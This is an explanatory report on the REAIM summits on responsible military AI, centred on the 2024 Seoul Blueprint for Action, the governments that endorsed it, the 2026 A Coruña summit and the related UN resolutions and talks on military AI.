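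On 1 August, about forty days before the summit, Lee's team briefed diplomats from around 90 countries. The team presented a provisional programme, the travel and other practical arrangements, and what it hoped the summit would produce. There would be two days of public discussions in two Seoul hotels, with a lunch and a round table for ministers on the second day. The public discussions would cover the effects of AI on peace and security, how to put responsible use into practice, and future governance. Registration was open to companies, researchers and civil society. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *Briefing Held for Diplomatic Corps in Korea* (2024) that the diplomats appreciated its efforts and promised to cooperate. The Korea Times' *Foreign ministry briefs foreign diplomats on REAIM conference preparations* (2024) relied on the ministry's press release, so it is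 not an independent account.

### From two co-hosts to five

In December 2023 the co-hosts were still South Korea and the Netherlands. Singapore helped host the Asian consultation in February, and by the interagency meeting in June the foreign ministry was calling Singapore a co-host of the summit. The ministry listed the same three countries as co-hosts on 1 August.

Kenya and the United Kingdom joined the public list of co-hosts in the last weeks before the summit. The Dutch embassy in Seoul included both in Netherlands and You's *Towards responsible AI in military domain* (2024), and Just Security also named five co-hosts. South Korea's foreign ministry confirmed the five in its account of the first day, *The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024 Opening Session* (2024). The Netherlands, Singapore and Kenya sent their defence ministers, and a senior defence official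 led the British delegation.

Singapore and Kenya had each helped to host a regional consultation, but so had Türkiye, Chile and Costa Rica, which did not become co-hosts of the summit. The United Kingdom became a co-host without having hosted a consultation. Just Security listed it and South Korea among the military powers that opposed any new binding instrument on autonomous weapons, so the British were unlikely to push the summit towards a treaty that the host did not want.

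The larger group gave REAIM an African co-host and a second Asian one, but Just Security wrote shortly before the summit that people still saw REAIM as a mainly Western initiative. Co-hosting led to a larger role for Kenya. In June 2026 it announced that it would host the fourth summit in Nairobi on 7 and 8 April 2027, according to Harjani (2026) in *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit*.

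## The Seoul summit and its Blueprint for Action

On 9 and 10 September 2024, South Korea held the summit Park had promised. The programme had three plenary discussions, 47 breakout sessions to which 62 organisations contributed, and a ministerial round table that Cho chaired on the second day. The summit closed with the Blueprint for Action, a non-binding document of 20 points.

More governments attended than in The Hague, which drew 80 national delegations. *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that representatives of "over 90 states" attended the round table. Joyce Lee's Reuters report *South Korea summit announces 'blueprint' for using AI in the military* and the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024) both give a figure of 96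 governments for the summit as a whole.

In two special sessions, people from companies and universities explained to policymakers what they should know about AI, and engineers discussed how to build policy into software. South Korean companies demonstrated military AI in a hotel lobby. The ministry wrote that the companies had used the occasion to promote their products and to learn about responsible use.

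### Cho's three aims

In *Opening Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul* (2024), Cho asked participants to work on "three A's": assessment, application, and anchoring governance. Assessment meant understanding the benefits and dangers of military AI well enough to set minimum limits, such as that AI must not help spread weapons of mass destruction. Application meant working out what "responsible" requires in practice, such as legal reviews, safeguards against misuse, and ways to stop autonomous weapons from making life-and-death decisions without appropriate human oversight. Anchoring governance meant agreeing on a framework that would hold these limits and practices in place and still adapt quickly to new technology. Cho said states could not do this alone.

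Cho also cited the Geneva Conventions, then 75 years old, as an example of what governments can achieve with a common purpose. The conventions are binding treaties, but he did not propose a treaty.

Cho's three aims match the subjects of the three plenaries and the three parts of the Blueprint. Because 35 countries had negotiated the text before the summit, he was largely introducing an existing document.

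*Closing Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul* (2024) calls the Blueprint "our collective answer to the Call to Action". "Answer" is fair, because the Call's endorsers had promised to continue the dialogue and the Blueprint explicitly builds on the Call, but "collective" is more doubtful, because the two documents had different supporters.

### The three parts of the Blueprint

The first part of the Blueprint for Action (REAIM, 2024), points 1 to 6, deals with international peace and security. It recognises that AI could make attacks more precise, help protect civilians and help verify arms control agreements. It also recognises that AI could fail because of design flaws or biased data, start an arms race or make it easier to go to war. It singles out five uses: weapons, decision support in combat, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations.

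Point 6 concerns the conflict with latecomers that Park had expected. The endorsers want strong controls to keep dangerous military AI away from "irresponsible actors" without undermining fair access to civilian AI. They do not explain how to do this when the same program can serve military and civilian purposes.

The second part, points 7 to 12, is about responsible use. Endorsers affirm that military AI must comply with international law. They also acknowledge six principles, including that systems should be reliable and that users should be able to understand and trace their outputs. The third part, points 13 to 20, is about future governance, including help for developing countries, the handling of data, and REAIM's relationship to other initiatives such as the American declaration and the autonomous weapons talks.

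### Nuclear weapons

Point 5 calls for preventing AI from helping states or terrorist groups obtain weapons of mass destruction. It also calls for keeping "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on using nuclear weapons.

The word "informing" extends human involvement beyond the final order. Suppose a warning program reports incoming missiles and recommends a response within minutes. If the president accepts the recommendation and nobody has checked the warning, a person has made the decision, but software alone has supplied the reason for it. Under the Blueprint's wording, people should be involved at the warning stage too. The text does not specify how much checking is enough, and it calls these decisions "sovereign", which leaves the arrangements to each nuclear power.

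In November 2024, two months after the summit, the leaders of China and the United States agreed that humans, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. RSIS's *The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game* (2025) treats this as part of a growing consensus, but that consensus has limits. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, for a resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The United States, which had endorsed the Blueprint, and Britain, which had co-hosted the Seoul summit, voted against it. Both had supported the principle of human control in Seoul, but they may have objected to other parts of the resolution.

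### Legal review and data

In point 11, the endorsers encourage "effective legal review procedures". Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires a similar review, in which states must determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon they develop or buy. RSIS points out that only a few countries have the capacity to do this, and that the treaty does not prescribe a method.

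AI makes the legal review of weapons harder. An army's lawyers can examine a new missile before it enters service and expect others of the same model to work the same way. But a program that recommends targets may not count as a weapon, and an update could change its recommendations soon after the lawyers have approved it. The Blueprint does not settle whether such a program needs a review, or whether an update requires a new one.

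Point 17, on data, is weaker still. The endorsers acknowledge that they need "further discussions" on rules for collecting, storing, processing, exchanging and deleting data. The subject matters because unsuitable training data can cause errors even when a program's code is sound. A program trained mainly on pictures of military vehicles in a desert may misjudge farm lorries in a snowy village, and an inspector who reads only the code will not find the fault. But armed forces keep their data secret, and RSIS sees no incentive for them to open it to outsiders.

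### How much more specific was it?

Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, told Lee that the 2023 summit had been "more about creating shared understanding, now we are getting more towards action". As the minister of a co-hosting country, he had an interest in describing it that way, but the texts support him on some points.

Lee lists human control over the use of nuclear weapons among the details that the Blueprint added. The Blueprint is also firmer on responsibility. Endorsers of the Call to Action said they "will work to ensure" that people stay answerable for decisions made with the help of AI, while the Blueprint's endorsers acknowledge that responsibility "can never be transferred to machines".

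The change on human oversight is smaller. The Blueprint drops the Call's reference to "human limitations" and refers specifically to human judgement and control over the use of force. But it calls only for "appropriate" involvement and "appropriate" measures, so each government can decide what that means. Cho had used the same word in his opening speech when discussing human oversight of autonomous weapons.

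Brekelmans also said, incorrectly, that the document laid out what kind of risk assessments governments should make. Point 10 mentions testing, monitoring and training as subjects for further discussion, and point 11 mentions "risk reduction measures", but neither describes an assessment.

### Who endorsed it

South Korea's foreign ministry reported that 61 states supported the Blueprint, four more than the 57 on the official list for the Call to Action. The United States supported it, but China did not, although it had endorsed the Call and taken part in negotiating the Blueprint. India and Israel attended but again did not endorse. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada says 30 participating countries did not endorse the Blueprint, though its own figures of 96 participants and 61 supporters imply at least 35.

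China does not appear to have given a public reason. At the round table its representative emphasised that China had launched its own Global Initiative for AI Governance in October 2023. Other explanations are analysts' speculation. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada reports that some observers suspect China wanted to be free to compete with the United States in military AI, at a time when American export controls were limiting its access to advanced chips. The foundation also suggests that China prefers UN frameworks to agreements it sees as Western.

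China later supported UN resolutions on the same subject, which fits the second explanation better. But a government can favour slow UN talks partly because they put few limits on its forces, so both explanations could be true.

South Korean officials told Lee that the Blueprint overlapped considerably with the American declaration. That probably made it easy for the United States to endorse. It may also have made the text less attractive to China, although there is no direct evidence of this.

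The regional consultations attracted few new supporters in South-East Asia. According to RSIS, only Singapore, Brunei and the Philippines had endorsed the Blueprint in the region by January 2025. Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam had not, although all four had attended the Singapore consultation.

### What companies and researchers could change

Cho said at the close of the summit that the Blueprint contained the "combined wisdom" of governments, academia, industry and civil society. The non-government groups had run sessions and advised officials, but governments had negotiated the text before most of the other participants reached Seoul. The Blueprint's last paragraph reflects this difference in status by inviting states to "join" it and welcoming everyone else to "support and associate with" it.

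Outsiders can have more influence over later texts. The Global Commission's experts published a report, *Responsible by Design*, in September 2025. Five months later, in the outcome document of the third summit, REAIM took note of the report and asked governments to develop a "responsible by design" approach, meaning that they consider responsible use from the first stages of planning a system.

Campaigners have had less success with demands that would restrict armies. At UN talks in June 2026, Privacy International's *Time to address the human rights implications of AI* (2026) called for a moratorium on AI systems for the use of force, including those that only advise commanders, until international rules and effective safeguards are in place. Governments did not agree to a moratorium.

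Companies may influence governance in ways that are harder to see. Many states insist that governance decisions "should remain the sole prerogative of states". *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026), an essay from SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute, argues that formal control does not guarantee independent decisions. If a ministry depends on a manufacturer to explain what a system can do, it may adopt the manufacturer's view of which rules are realistic. The special sessions in Seoul could help officials ask better questions, but they also gave industry a chance to teach the people who would write the rules.

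### Commitment and money

RSIS made the most practical criticism of the Blueprint, that it had no guidance on implementation and no resources behind it. The text supports this criticism. Endorsers use the word "commit" in only three of the 20 points, which cover further discussions, cooperation on training and expertise, and continued dialogue. A government could keep all three commitments without changing how its army buys or tests any system.

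RSIS proposed that each of the five co-hosts lead a working group on one subject, that endorsing countries help pay for the Global Commission to support them, and that the regional consultations become permanent. A government that hesitates to fund a global body might pay for training in its own region, where it has more say over the spending.

The same commentary also includes an argument for proceeding gradually. A binding agreement may not come soon, if at all, and until then shared expectations may be the only restraint available. On this view, the Blueprint was useful because it recorded agreement on points that governments could later develop. For instance, an army that has publicly accepted the need for legal reviews can expect to be questioned if it never conducts any.

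Working groups alone would not have solved the problem. Governments that supported the American declaration formed three in November 2024, on assurance, accountability and oversight. Harjani reports that all work on the declaration paused after the US administration changed two months later. Although the declaration had more detailed measures than the Blueprint, it still depended on one government's continued interest.

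### A Coruña

Cho's closing speech contained no offer like the one Park had made in The Hague. Officials told Lee that they were discussing when and where to hold the next summit, and in January 2025 it still had no date or host. The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, with 85 government delegations.

The A Coruña summit's outcome document, *Pathways to Action*, has 28 points and is the most practical of the three. It asks governments to consider risk assessments before they deploy a system, to test each system for defined uses, to keep audit trails and to think about naming a national official for responsible AI. It also calls on states to "conduct" legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, whereas endorsers in Seoul had encouraged the development of review procedures. The text suggests exchange visits and crisis hotlines, both voluntary. It addresses human limitations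 more usefully than before, saying that governments should take training and fatigue into account when they decide how closely people must be involved. It does not mention nuclear weapons.

Fewer governments supported the A Coruña declaration. Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported only 35 signatures when the summit closed. The official list, in the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has since grown to 45. At least 28 are European and four are African. South Korea is on the list, but the United States and China are not.

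| Summit | Outcome document | Points | Endorsing governments | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | 25 | 57 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 20 | 61 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 28 | 45 | No | No |

The Blueprint was more specific than the Call and still gained supporters, which suggests that governments do not drop out simply because the texts become more demanding. Harjani blames a delay that broke the annual rhythm of the summits and cost them momentum. That is not quite convincing, because the gap between the second and third summits was about 17 months, shorter than the almost 19 months between the first two. Uncertainty about the next host may have done more damage than the wait, since governments knew after The Hague who would host next. The change of administration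 in Washington probably explains the American absence better than anything in the text.

### From REAIM to the United Nations

South Korea and the Netherlands also raised military AI at the UN General Assembly. Their first resolution there, 79/239, asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of states and others on the subject, focusing on matters other than autonomous weapons. The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved the draft in November 2024 by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. North Korea and Russia voted against it, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The Dutch representative said that more than 60 delegations had co-sponsored it.

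Such a vote is much easier to win than endorsements for a summit document, because the resolution mostly asked for a report. Still, the resolution brought the subject into a forum that China accepted and that Russia could not call closed.

The second resolution, 80/58, set up three days of informal talks in Geneva. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States, which had supported the 2024 text, joined Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi in voting against it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American explanation that the resolution risked starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance. This objection to a UN role does not explain why the United States also did not join the A Coruña document.

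The talks took place from 15 to 17 June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, calls them the first such gathering under UN auspices. Experts described systems already in use, including the Maven Smart System, which had helped US forces identify targets in Iran earlier that year. Many participants feared that faster decisions would leave commanders less time for judgement and lead to more civilian deaths. Proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to exchanges of information, but participants reached no consensus. Song Si-Jin, a South Korean ambassador, suggested that states spend the following months considering next steps for the General Assembly.

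Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* found that most states wanted a new UN process, and that many favoured a working group open to every member. China supported the idea. The United States did not attend. Russia said it would accept talks in which all the major powers took part and decided by consensus, which would let any one of them block a result. It also called REAIM "destructive", an attempt by a few countries to impose ready-made solutions on the rest. That complaint has some merit because Russia was excluded from the summits, but Russia had also opposed the UN resolutions.

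SIPRI reports that on 30 October 2026 the First Committee adopted a further resolution, which provides for structured dialogues in Geneva in 2027 and 2028. *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026), on the South Korean government's website, describes it as South Korea's third joint text with the Netherlands in three years. The dialogues will run alongside the autonomous weapons talks, which governments extended for two years in November, so small delegations will have to follow both.

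REAIM will also continue. According to Just Security, some observers had expected A Coruña to be the last summit until Kenya offered to host the next one. Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, announced this at a conference in Geneva two days after the UN talks ended. The Kenya News Agency's *Kenya secures hosting rights for global military AI summit* notes that the summit will be the first in Africa. Harjani would like Kenya to give lower priority to another outcome document. He suggests working groups that write guidelines on specific problems, a permanent forum for companies, and regional meetings that train officials as well as consult them.
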